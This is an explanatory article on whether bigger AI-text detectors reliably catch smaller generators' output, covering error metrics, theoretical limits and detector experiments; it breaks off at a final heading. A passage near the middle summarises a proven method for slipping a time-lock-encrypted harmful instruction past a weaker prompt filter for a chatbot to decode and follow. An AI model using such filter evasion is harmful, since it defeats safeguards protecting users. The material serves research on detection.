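# Do Bigger Detector Models Reliably Catch the Outputs of Smaller Generator Models?

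## What is being compared when a detector is called bigger than a generator?

Detecting AI-generated content means distinguishing text, images, speech and other material made by machines from material made by people. A generator produces the content, and a detector judges whether a machine made a given item. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as a function that returns 1 for text from a large language model (a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next) and 0 for text from a person. Spam and malware filtering is a similar but older task, except that the filter looks for harmful items, regardless of who or what wrote them.

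Many generators and detectors are now neural networks of the same general type, so size is a natural way to compare them. A defender with more computing power than the attacker might then expect to catch whatever the attacker's smaller model produces. Testing that expectation requires defining "bigger" and "catch", each of which can mean several things.

### Four settings

In text, the generator might be a chatbot that writes a student's essay one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the program picks one. The detector might be a commercial product that gives the finished essay a score. In images, the generator might produce a photograph of a person who does not exist. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency,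 mentions convolutional neural networks, a design well suited to pictures, among the detectors for such fakes.

Spam has a generator in a looser sense, which can be a person, a language model, or a script that disguises a message. The detector is a filter such as Gmail's, which has to withstand tricks including look-alike letters, invisible characters and stuffed keywords (Google, 2023). For malware, the generator is a person who produces a malicious file by hand or with a toolkit. The detector may be a classifier like those in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), built around a collection of 3.2 million files. It judges a Windows program without running it, using 2,568 numbers that describe features such as its size, headers and suspicious strings. In both of these older fields, there is often no generator model with parameters to count, so the detector has to be compared with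 the attacker's effort or computing.

### Three kinds of detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI text. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company built one from a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document they selected, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier could not separate human from AI text by topic alone. They trained a first version, ran it over the pool, collected the human documents it wrongly flagged, made mirrors of those, and trained again, repeating the cycle for as long as it helped. On human documents outside the training pool, the share wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. The approach's weakness is that it depends on its examples, and classifiers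 of this kind have often done badly on text unlike their training material.

A likelihood scorer needs no labelled examples. It assumes that, because generators favour probable tokens, their text will look more probable to a language model than similar text by a person. The scorer runs a passage through a language model and combines the probabilities of the successive tokens. DetectGPT, a well-known scorer from 2023, also uses a second model to reword the passage slightly many times, and treats a large drop in probability from the original to the rewordings as a sign of machine authorship. The generator itself is the natural choice of scoring model, but a defender often has no access to it and must use a substitute. Emi and Spero point out that the scores can also mislead, because famous human documents such as the Declaration of Independence appear in the training data of language models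 and so look highly probable too.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that someone asks whether an item is machine-made. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models the same instructions and one document at a time, with no tools or reference texts. Each model had to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the prose came from AI, with 0.5 or more counting as a verdict of "AI". The procedure does not train the models for this task. The judge can also be the model that wrote the text, in which case the detector and generator are the same size.

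### What "bigger" can mean

People usually call a detector bigger than a generator when it has more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This count can mislead because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version of Google's Gemma 4 that has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion per token, because most layers send the token to a few of their many sub-networks. If this model were the generator and the detector used all of its 7 billion parameters on every token, the generator would have more parameters in total, but the detector would use more per token.

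Training compute, the total arithmetic used to set a model's parameters, depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest models from each family in its experiments are close in size, with 12 billion parameters for Pythia and 14 billion for Qwen2.5. But Pythia's developers trained on about 300 billion tokens and Qwen's on 18 trillion, sixty times as many.

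Compute per item is the amount of computation a model uses on a single essay or email. It can change while the parameters stay the same, for instance when a chat model reasons at length before answering.

Detectors also differ in how much data their developers used to train them for detection, and more is not always better. Emi and Spero found that adding randomly chosen examples stopped helping at around 40,000 for each type of text, and that accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million examples. The later improvement came from choosing harder examples. The source of the examples matters as well as their number. A small classifier trained on thousands of samples from the generator it is tested against may well beat a large one trained on none.

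Size is also different from general capability, which is how well a model does across a wide range of tasks. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, so Desai and colleagues compare their judges by an index of scores on general benchmarks. This kind of experiment can show that more capable models detect better, but it cannot separate the effect of size from that of better data or training.

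### Is the detector usually the larger one?

Trained text classifiers with published sizes are usually smaller than the generators whose text they detect. Pangram has released two open classifiers, with 355 million and 3 billion parameters. It trained them on texts from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also tested them on texts from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, more than twenty times the size of the larger classifier. The biggest open generators are far larger. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* lists Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, at 975 billion parameters.

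| System | Role | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram classifiers | Text detectors | 355 million and 3 billion | Pangram |
| RADAR-Vicuna-7B | Text detector, a baseline in the NIST study | 7 billion | Iyer and colleagues |
| Pythia spam classifiers | Experimental spam detectors | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion | Howe and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Text generator | 25.2 billion, about 3.8 billion per token | Raschka |
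| Llama 3.3 70B | Text generator | 70 billion | Pangram |
| Inkling | Text generator | 975 billion | Raschka |

Sometimes the detector is the larger model, as when one of the largest models in existence is prompted to judge text from a model that someone runs at home. This is where people would most naturally hope that a bigger detector would succeed, but most screening doesn't work this way, mainly because of cost.

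A defender has to look at everything. Google puts the spam that Gmail blocks at nearly 10 million emails a minute, and the filter has to check the genuine mail as well. Desai and colleagues calculate that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the cheaper strong judges, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, with an average length of about 750 words. Ten million such documents would cost $270,000, and another ten million would arrive a minute later. Even in the study itself, the judge with the highest accuracy on a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2, was too expensive to run on the full collection of more than 36,000. (List prices are a poor guide to computing, however. The same study puts the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 at $376 per 1,000 documents.)

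Defenders at this scale therefore have a strong reason to make their detectors smaller. When Google replaced the part of the Gmail filter that turns text into numbers, it could shrink the rest of the model. The filter's use of Google's machine-learning chips fell by 83%, and it caught more spam.

An attacker may need to get only one item past the detector and can use a lot of compute on it. In one attack that Howe and colleagues studied, a program adds ten tokens to an email, then repeatedly swaps them for others that push the spam classifier towards the wrong answer. It starts afresh for every email. Howe and colleagues therefore compare the attacker's compute per item with the compute the defender uses for extra training, which protects all items at once. Suppose a defender has 1,000 times as much compute for checking emails as the attacker has for the attack, but must spread it over 10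 million emails while the attacker works on one. The attacker can then use 10,000 times as much compute on that email as the defender can.

### Measuring errors

Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as machine-made. Iyer and colleagues set out the usual measures. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags. Machine-made items that it doesn't flag are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

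Some products also return a verdict between "human" and "machine", and the tester has to decide how to count it. When the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, it counted a "Mixed" verdict on a wholly machine-written passage as a miss. A more lenient rule would have raised their detection rates.

A third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still fail at the threshold an operator needs. Suppose that 5% of genuine texts, perhaps stiff official letters, score higher than every machine-made text, and that all other genuine texts score lower. The AUC is then 0.95. But an operator who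 accepts wrongly flagging only 1% of genuine texts must set the threshold above every machine-made text, so the detector catches none of them.

How reliable a flag is also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are machine-made. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% might check 1,000 items, of which 5% are machine-made.

- Of the 50 machine-made items, it flags 47.5 on average.
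- Of the 950 genuine items, it flags 9.5.
- Of the 57 flags, 47.5 are right, or about 83%.

In general, with base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If only 1% of the items are machine-made, just 49% of the same detector's flags are correct. The false-positive rate has an equally strong effect. At 10%, the level at which the NIST study reports detection rates, the detector wrongly flags 95 of the original 1,000 items, twice the number it flags correctly. Emi and Spero criticize a rival product with a false-positive rate of 9.24% for the same reason, because most of its flags will be wrong where most documents are human-written.

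Detectors should face a strict limit on false positives. Desai and colleagues argue that falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing an AI text, at least when a student's grade or an author's prize is at stake. Mail providers face a similar problem when they hide a genuine message. A detector is reliable if it misses few machine-made items at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 1% or less. Overall accuracy and AUC are weaker evidence, useful mainly when researchers have measured nothing better.

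### Known, unseen and evasive generators

The same detector can perform very well or very poorly depending on what it is tested on. The easiest test uses new outputs from a known generator, meaning one whose outputs were in the detector's training data. Testing Pangram's open classifiers on new texts from GPT-4.1 is an example.

Text from an unseen generator, one that supplied no training examples, is harder to detect. Iyer and colleagues warn that detectors are often tied to particular generators and may fail on others. Emi and Spero still report that their classifier detected text from seven unseen open models, one of them with 72 billion parameters, at rates above 99.6% with a false-positive rate of 1%. "Unseen" is a matter of degree, though, since a new model may write much like an older one that did supply examples. With a prompted judge, it is even harder to tell whether a generator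 is unseen, because outsiders cannot inspect the judge's training data. Desai and colleagues partly address this by adding texts that appeared after the judges' training had ended.

Malware researchers can run a version of this test by training on older files and testing on newer ones. Joyce and colleagues train on files from 52 weeks and test on files from the following 12, which include malware families that had not appeared before. They also keep a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all initially missed. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the classifier released with the dataset detects 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false-positive rate, close to the worked example above, and does substantially worse on the challenge set. However, the challenge files had evaded other products, and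 nobody had designed them to evade this classifier.

In the hardest test, the attacker changes the generator or its output to escape detection. The change can be as simple as asking a chatbot to imitate a particular author, as in one condition of Epoch AI's test. It can also be part of a long contest, as in the NIST study, where generator teams could see how their summaries had fared against the detectors and then submit new ones, while detector teams improved their detectors.

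The difficulty of this third test depends on the attacker's access to the detector. One attack in the experiments by Howe and colleagues tries random additions until one works or the budget runs out, and needs only the classifier's classifications. The token-swapping attack also needs access to the classifier's inner workings, which it uses to calculate the most promising changes. A detector that withstands an attacker limited to a few random attempts may still fail against one who has a copy of it and time to test attacks on it.

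## What limits every detector, whatever its size?

Even a detector with unlimited computing power makes mistakes if people and machines sometimes produce the same text. A two-line thank-you note could come from either, and the wording can't show which. The amount of overlap between human writing and the generator's output limits how accurate any detector can be.

### The overlap between human and machine text

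Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the ceiling by imagining two lotteries over all possible essays. The human lottery draws essay *x* with probability *H*(*x*), and the machine lottery draws it with probability *M*(*x*). The total variation distance (TV) between them is half the sum of the differences over all essays:

TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the machine are equally likely to write each essay, and 1 if no essay can come from both. Suppose there are only three possible essays. People write them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the machine with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the TV is half their sum, or 0.3.

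TV is also the largest possible difference between a detector's detection rate and its false-positive rate. In the example, a detector that flags only the third essay catches 50% of the machine's output and wrongly flags 20% of people's, a difference of 0.3, which no other rule exceeds.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn this into a limit on the AUC. At a false-positive rate of *f*, the detection rate can be at most *f* + TV, or 100% if that is lower. The AUC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, and averaging the ceiling gives

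AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives | Lowest possible error with equal numbers of human and machine items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

At a strict threshold, a detector with an AUC of 0.875 still misses almost half of the machine-made items. Catching 90% of them with 1% false positives requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 between the human and machine distributions. The bound holds for any two distributions, so it applies to images and speech as well as text.

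Sadasivan and colleagues also tested whether larger generators come closer to human text. Nobody can compute the TV for ordinary prose because there are too many possible passages, so they used two simplified versions of the problem. In one, they trained small neural networks to imitate three-token sequences drawn from a random table of probabilities, using 20,000 examples. The exact TV fell as the networks got larger. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, with web text like its training data. They replaced each token with one of five vocabulary groups, which left few enough patterns to count. The estimated TV again fell as the model grew. Because grouping tokens hides many differences, this experiment shows the direction of the trend but not how close the models' text is to human text.

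This evidence suggests that a smaller generator leaves a wider gap, which helps a defender trying to detect its outputs. But the gap is the same whether the detector is small or large.

### Longer texts

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound but point out that it applies to all the text the detector is given. With more text from the same source, the TV rises, approaching 1 exponentially fast as long as the two distributions differ at all. Their example is a Twitter account, where a detector can analyze many posts together.

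For example, let a fair coin stand for a person, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time for a machine. The detector sees tosses from one of the coins and has to say which coin it was. For a single toss, the TV is 0.1. The best rule is to answer "machine" on heads, which is wrong for 50% of the fair coin's tosses and 40% of the biased coin's. With many tosses, the best rule is to answer "machine" if more than about 55% are heads. Mistakes become rarer as the number of tosses grows, because the share of heads settles near the coin's true probability of heads.

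| Tosses | Average error | Detection rate with at most 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | over 99.9% |

A smaller bias takes many more tosses to detect. If the biased coin lands heads only 55% of the time, the TV for one toss is 0.05, half as large, and the detector needs about four times as many tosses for the same accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar rule for text, in which the number of samples needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/TV². *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that for some pairs of models no test can make errors fall faster than exponentially, so one can't expect a faster rate in general.

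Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support this. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.73 when given one passage and 0.97 when given two from the same source. Two detectors released by OpenAI improved from near chance to about 0.9 as the passages got longer.

Unlike the coin tosses, sentences in an essay are not independent. They share a topic and a style, so each new one adds less information. In an extreme case, if every toss were recorded ten times, 1,000 entries would contain only as much information as 100 tosses, and the error would be 16% instead of 0.07%. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, which requires more text when the dependence is stronger.

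Sadasivan and colleagues object that the extra text is often unavailable. A teacher can't ask for several more essays to check one, and a person may have written some of a bot's posts. Attackers can also keep their messages short. Schnell notes that the two results are compatible. More text never makes the best possible detector worse, but without further assumptions, its errors aren't guaranteed to disappear.

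### The best possible test

The rule for the coins is a likelihood ratio test. For each toss, the detector divides the probability under the biased coin by the probability under the fair one, which gives 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails. It multiplies the results and outputs "machine" if the product is above 1, or above some higher threshold if false positives must be rare. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false-positive rate.

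For text, the ratio is *M*(*x*)/*H*(*x*). A detector could compute it by dividing the generator's probability for each token by the probability that a person would have written that token at that point, then multiplying the results.

Size matters here because real detectors can only approximate this ratio, and a larger network with more training data may come closer. Greater size can help a lot if a small detector's approximation is far off, but only a little if it is already close. Researchers have to measure how close a given detector is because they can't work it out from the theory.

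A detector also needs to know both distributions. If it has the generator's weights, prompt and settings, it can calculate *M*(*x*) exactly. But the ratio also requires the probability that a person would write the passage, and no existing program calculates that, so detectors rely on substitutes. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025), which assumes access to the generator's probabilities, takes its human text from large collections such as Wikipedia. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) compares each passage with one machine reference and one human reference. Its score is exactly a likelihood ratio only under a model in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A large language model trained on human text could also serve as a substitute, and a larger model may well be a better one.

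A deeper problem is that human writing has no single distribution. Schoolchildren, novelists and scientists working in a second language all write differently. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays were now partly machine-written. The detectors had apparently relied on how predictable the text was, and the original essays were predictable.

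Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They reported near-perfect separation and found no sign of bias against non-native writers. This did not require a bigger detector than those in the first experiment. The advantage was that the group built and tested the detectors with human essays from the same setting.

If a detector is based on a wrong model of how someone writes, longer texts make its errors more likely. Suppose one person's coin lands heads 58% of the time, but the detector treats all human coins as fair. The 55% rule wrongly flags this person 69% of the time with 100 tosses and 97% of the time with 1,000.

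### When the detector has limited computing power

So far, the detector has had unlimited time. With a realistic limit, even two sources that hardly overlap may be impossible to tell apart.

The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The program has at most 2^256 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length. The TV between its output and true randomness is therefore almost exactly 1, and a detector with unlimited time could recognize the output by trying every seed.

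No computer could try all 2^256 seeds, though, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no other efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. Making the detector a thousand times faster only offsets about ten extra bits in the seed, which add almost no work for the generator. A small program can therefore evade a detector with vastly more computing power, so bigger detectors do not always catch the outputs of smaller generators.

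This doesn't carry over directly to language models. In the example, the genuine items are random strings, which a short program can imitate so well that only the seed would reveal the imitation. Nobody has such a program for human writing. Language models differ from people in word choice and in how they build sentences and arguments, and no cryptography hides these differences.

Ordinary language models use pseudorandom numbers to pick each token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that this makes the TV bound irrelevant, because a model with a limited set of seeds can produce only a tiny share of all possible texts, which puts the TV close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no efficient detector can exploit this if the attacker chooses the seed at random. They prove that the bound still holds for efficient detectors, with the TV calculated as if the model used true randomness, plus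 a negligible correction. That TV still reflects the differences between the model's text and human text.

#### How big must a generator be to fool a detector?

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove one such limit for recurrent networks, which read text token by token and keep a running memory. Any detector that can tell the generator's continuations from genuine ones can be used to improve the generator, because making the flagged continuations slightly less likely brings the generator closer to the text it learned from. So no detector up to a certain size can succeed if training has already made the generator's predictions as good as its size allows and a slightly larger model would hardly do better.

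The generator size that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the detector's size multiplied by *k*²/*ε*⁴. *k* is the number of tokens the detector examines at a time, and *ε* is the largest allowed difference between the rates at which it flags generated and genuine text. If *k* is 100 and *ε* is 0.1, the multiplier is 100 million, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers only generators enormously larger than the detector. Smaller generators might still evade detection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also concerns imitation of the training text, which is the goal for base models but only one of the goals for chatbots.

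Some flaws are much easier to spot than to avoid. Cao and Vempala mention a text that lists the prime factors of a large number. If factoring is as hard as experts generally assume, a model that writes one token at a time will get the factors wrong once the numbers are big enough. Checking the answer mostly takes multiplication, so a small detector could catch a very large generator's errors.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) studies image generators that learn by competing against a detector. It shows that a detector with *p* parameters can be almost unable to distinguish a full distribution from a large enough random sample of it. The necessary sample size grows only slightly faster than *p*. A generator could therefore store that many randomly chosen photographs and output one at random each time. It would repeat a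 fixed set, while real photographs vary endlessly, but every detector of that size would miss the difference. This happens because there are only so many essentially different detectors with *p* parameters, and a large enough sample gives nearly the same average result as the full distribution on all of them.

All those photographs take up more space than the detector's parameters, so this is not a case of a small generator beating a large detector. Each photograph is also genuine, so a detector that judges one image at a time is right to let it through. The result mainly shows why a failure to detect needs careful interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a limited detector may find no difference either because the distributions are close or because the detector is too weak. In the second case, a larger detector might succeed.

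#### Filters weaker than the model they screen

Detectors used for mass screening are often much smaller than the models whose text they check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can exploit such a difference when a filter screens the prompts going into a chatbot. The method has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction using a time-lock puzzle. Solving the puzzle means squaring a number over and over, with each step depending on the last. The attacker has a shortcut, because the calculation involves the product of two prime numbers that only the attacker knows.
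2. The attacker uses a small language model to write an innocent-looking prompt, with the encrypted bits replacing the random numbers that normally pick the words.
3. The chatbot recovers the bits from the words, does the squaring and follows the instruction.

If time-lock puzzles are secure, a filter that runs much faster than the chatbot can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

Another of their theorems applies to filters on a model's output, even filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, there is a second one with a similar running time whose outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, but these outputs are harmful by a standard that neither the model nor the filter can apply.

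Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in contrived ways. Their theorems also concern recognizing harm rather than machine-generated text. The output theorem compares two models, so if text from the first is recognizably machine-made, text from the second is too. The results fit malware detection more closely, because the defender must know what a file will do. Even unlimited time may not be enough for that. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that an error-free monitor exists only if some program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden, and the same kind of obstacle rules out a perfect virus detector.

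### Assumptions that real systems break

The TV bound assumes that each item comes entirely from a person or entirely from a machine. Schnell's own article is a counterexample, since GPT-5.6 Pro wrote portions of the early drafts and Schnell then rewrote most of the sections. Whether a detector is right about such a text depends on what we decide to count as machine-made, and so does the TV itself.

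The bound also treats the two distributions as fixed, but companies replace their models, users change their prompts, and people adapt their writing to the tools they use. An attacker can try several generators and prompts and keep the combination whose output is closest to human text. The smallest TV among the attacker's options then matters more to a defender than the TV of a typical chatbot.

Other departures from the theory help the defender. The bound limits only what a detector can learn from the item itself, but a mail filter can also consider who sent a message, and a teacher can ask a student to explain an argument. A company can also watermark its model's text by adding a hidden pattern to the choice of words, which increases the TV.

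Text from ordinary chatbots may be far from the limit even without a watermark. If Emi and Spero's rates for unseen models are accurate (over 99.6% detected at 1% false positives), the TV between the machine and human texts in their test was at least 0.98, so overlap between the two can't explain why another detector would miss many of the same texts.

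## Does a larger trained classifier catch a smaller model's text?

A larger classifier usually catches a smaller model's text if it has trained on text from that model, produced with similar settings and on similar subjects. Without such training, it may do little better than guessing. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, when several groups trained detectors of different sizes against families of generators of known sizes.

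### Grover against Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, ran the most direct test. They built Grover, a language model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date, author and website. They trained it in three sizes (124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters) on the same 120 gigabytes of news. To turn a Grover model into a detector, they added a small layer that uses the network's internal state at the end of an article to label the article "human" or "machine".

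The researchers trained each detector on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles, then tested it on 8,000 others, half of them human-written. The generators used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold *p*, then draws the next token from those. For each pair of detector and generator, the researchers tried six values of *p* between 0.9 and 1 (which keeps every token). They reported the result for the value that made detection hardest on a separate set of articles.

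| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy on 1.5B Grover | On 355M Grover | On 124M Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
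| FastText (short word sequences) | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

In tests among Grover models, detectors were right about 90% of the time against a generator of their own size, at least 98.7% of the time against a smaller one, and less than 80% of the time against a larger one. This is the best evidence that a defender might be able to rely on using a detector larger than the generator.

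However, Zellers and colleagues did not report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. With equal numbers of human and machine articles, an accuracy of 98.7% could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 2.6%. At 91.6% accuracy, if the errors were split evenly between human and machine articles, the detector would wrongly flag 8.4% of human articles, far too many for a news platform.

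### Training data against size

The other rows show that accuracy depended on more than size. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover, but OpenAI trained it on general web pages. The 355-million-parameter GPT-2 detector was less accurate than the 124-million-parameter Grover detector against all three generators. Against the smallest generator, the GPT-2 detector's accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 90.0% for the Grover detector.

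The 355-million-parameter Grover and GPT-2 detectors allow a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in their pretraining text. Grover outperformed GPT-2 by 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on the generator. Increasing the Grover detector from 124 million to 355 million parameters added 8 to 12 points. In this experiment, pretraining on the right kind of text helped slightly more than nearly tripling the number of parameters.

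The Grover detectors also had two advantages that defenders rarely have. When the detector and generator were the same size, the detector started from a copy of the generator saved after 700,000 of its 800,000 training steps. Whatever their sizes, both models had learned from the same news articles. A defender would have neither advantage against an attacker who trained a private model on other text.

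### The traces that sampling leaves

Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover is good at catching Grover-written text because it can detect traces of how the generator picked the words. When the generator samples from all possible tokens, it occasionally draws a very improbable one. It then has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data, and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. In the researchers' measurements, the largest Grover model assigned this unrestricted text a lower probability than human text, and the gap grew with length.

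Discarding the improbable tokens reduces the drift but leaves another trace. If *p* is 0.96 and the model's probabilities describe human writing well, a person picks a token from the discarded 4% about once in every 25 tokens. The chance that a human text of *n* tokens contains none of these is 0.96^*n*, or about 1 in 59 for 100 tokens and 1 in 700 million for 500. Grover's text never contains any, so for a detector that knows where the cutoff lies at each step, their absence from a long text is very strong evidence that Grover wrote it. Detection was hardest with *p* between roughly 0.94 and 0.98, where neither trace was at its most obvious.

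The cutoff depends on the generator's own probabilities. A detector with a different model of language would put the cutoff in a different place, which may be why BERT did worse despite extra training on news. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas Grover predicts each token from the ones before it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that the value of *p* that made text hardest to detect was much lower for the larger BERT than for a Grover detector of about the same size.

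The experiment also depended on having thousands of examples. In another test, the defender had only a few articles from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, as a platform might after blocking a new account. When the detector trained on 16 to 256 of these articles and no other machine-written text, its accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover model to bring the training set up to 5,000 raised accuracy to about 78%. Accuracy approached 92% only as articles from the 1.5-billion-parameter generator made up more of the set.

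### A different kind of detector

Later in 2019, OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) took a different view of which models make the best detectors. OpenAI trained detectors on text from four sizes of GPT-2, starting some from GPT-2 itself and others from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that also reads in both directions and is poorly suited to writing text. The RoBERTa detectors were consistently more accurate than GPT-2 detectors of equal capacity. The 356-million-parameter RoBERTa detector identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a model about four times its size, with about 95% accuracy.

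A Grover detector of nearly the same size scored only 79.5% against a generator four times as large. The tests used different kinds of text, and the Grover experiment reported results for the worst sampling setting, so the whole difference can't be credited to RoBERTa. But the RoBERTa result shows that a detector need not resemble the generator, and that a good starting model can make up for being much smaller.

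The same study found that a change in sampling could defeat a detector. In top-k sampling, the generator chooses each token from only the *k* most probable, here 40. A large RoBERTa detector trained on top-k text from the biggest GPT-2 was 99.1% accurate on more text of that kind. When the same GPT-2 could draw from its whole vocabulary, accuracy fell to 50.2%. The detector did no better on unrestricted text from the smallest GPT-2 (50.5%), a model about a third of the detector's size. Training on nucleus-sampled text worked much better across all the settings.

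### From one generator size to another

A defender may have to train on one size of generator and face another. Solaiman and colleagues tested this with the large RoBERTa detector. Their results for nucleus sampling include the following accuracies:

| Size of GPT-2 in training | Tested on 124M | Tested on 774M | Tested on 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 99.3% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 774 million | 98.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% |
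| 1.5 billion | 96.9% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

A detector trained on the largest model's text also caught the smaller models' text, but one trained on the smallest model's text did much worse on the largest model's text.

*Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection* (Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov, 2022) found the same with six detectors, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. The detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 26.5 points from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest.

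Some of the larger detectors lost the most accuracy. The larger BERT lost 31.2 points and the smaller one 16.5, while a small ELECTRA lost 15.5. Each drop is measured from the detector's own starting accuracy, and the small detectors may have started lower. But the smaller BERT would have finished below the larger one only if it had started more than 14.7 points behind. Across 60 variations of the generators, small versions of a detector were only 4.6% less accurate on average, so the larger BERT probably ended up less accurate than the smaller one, perhaps because it had fitted the smallest generator's peculiarities more closely.

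Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an apparently opposite result in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*. They trained a separate large ELECTRA detector on text from each of 13 generators. Detectors trained on a medium-sized model worked well on its larger relative, and on news and film reviews, transfer from medium to large worked better than transfer from large to medium. On GPT-4 news text, the detector trained on GPT-3 scored 3.64 points lower than the one trained on GPT-4. In the other direction, the gap was 5.46 points. Pu and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized model makes the same kinds of errors as a large one, but a wider range of them.

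Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure the loss. Pu and colleagues compare each detector with one trained on the target generator, so their measure leaves out the added difficulty of catching larger generators. OpenAI's figures show the same pattern as Pu's when the training and target generators are close in size. A detector loses only 0.3 points on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 when it is trained on the 774-million model instead, but 1.3 points in the reverse case.

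Whether a detector is trained on the smaller or the larger model's text matters more when the two models differ greatly in size. A detector trained on text from the 124-million-parameter model loses 16.7 points when tested on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while one trained and tested the other way round loses 2.4. A defender who lacks text from the attacker's exact model can therefore use text from a model of similar size in the same family. If the only models available differ greatly in size from the attacker's, the largest is the safest choice.

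### How much does detector size add?

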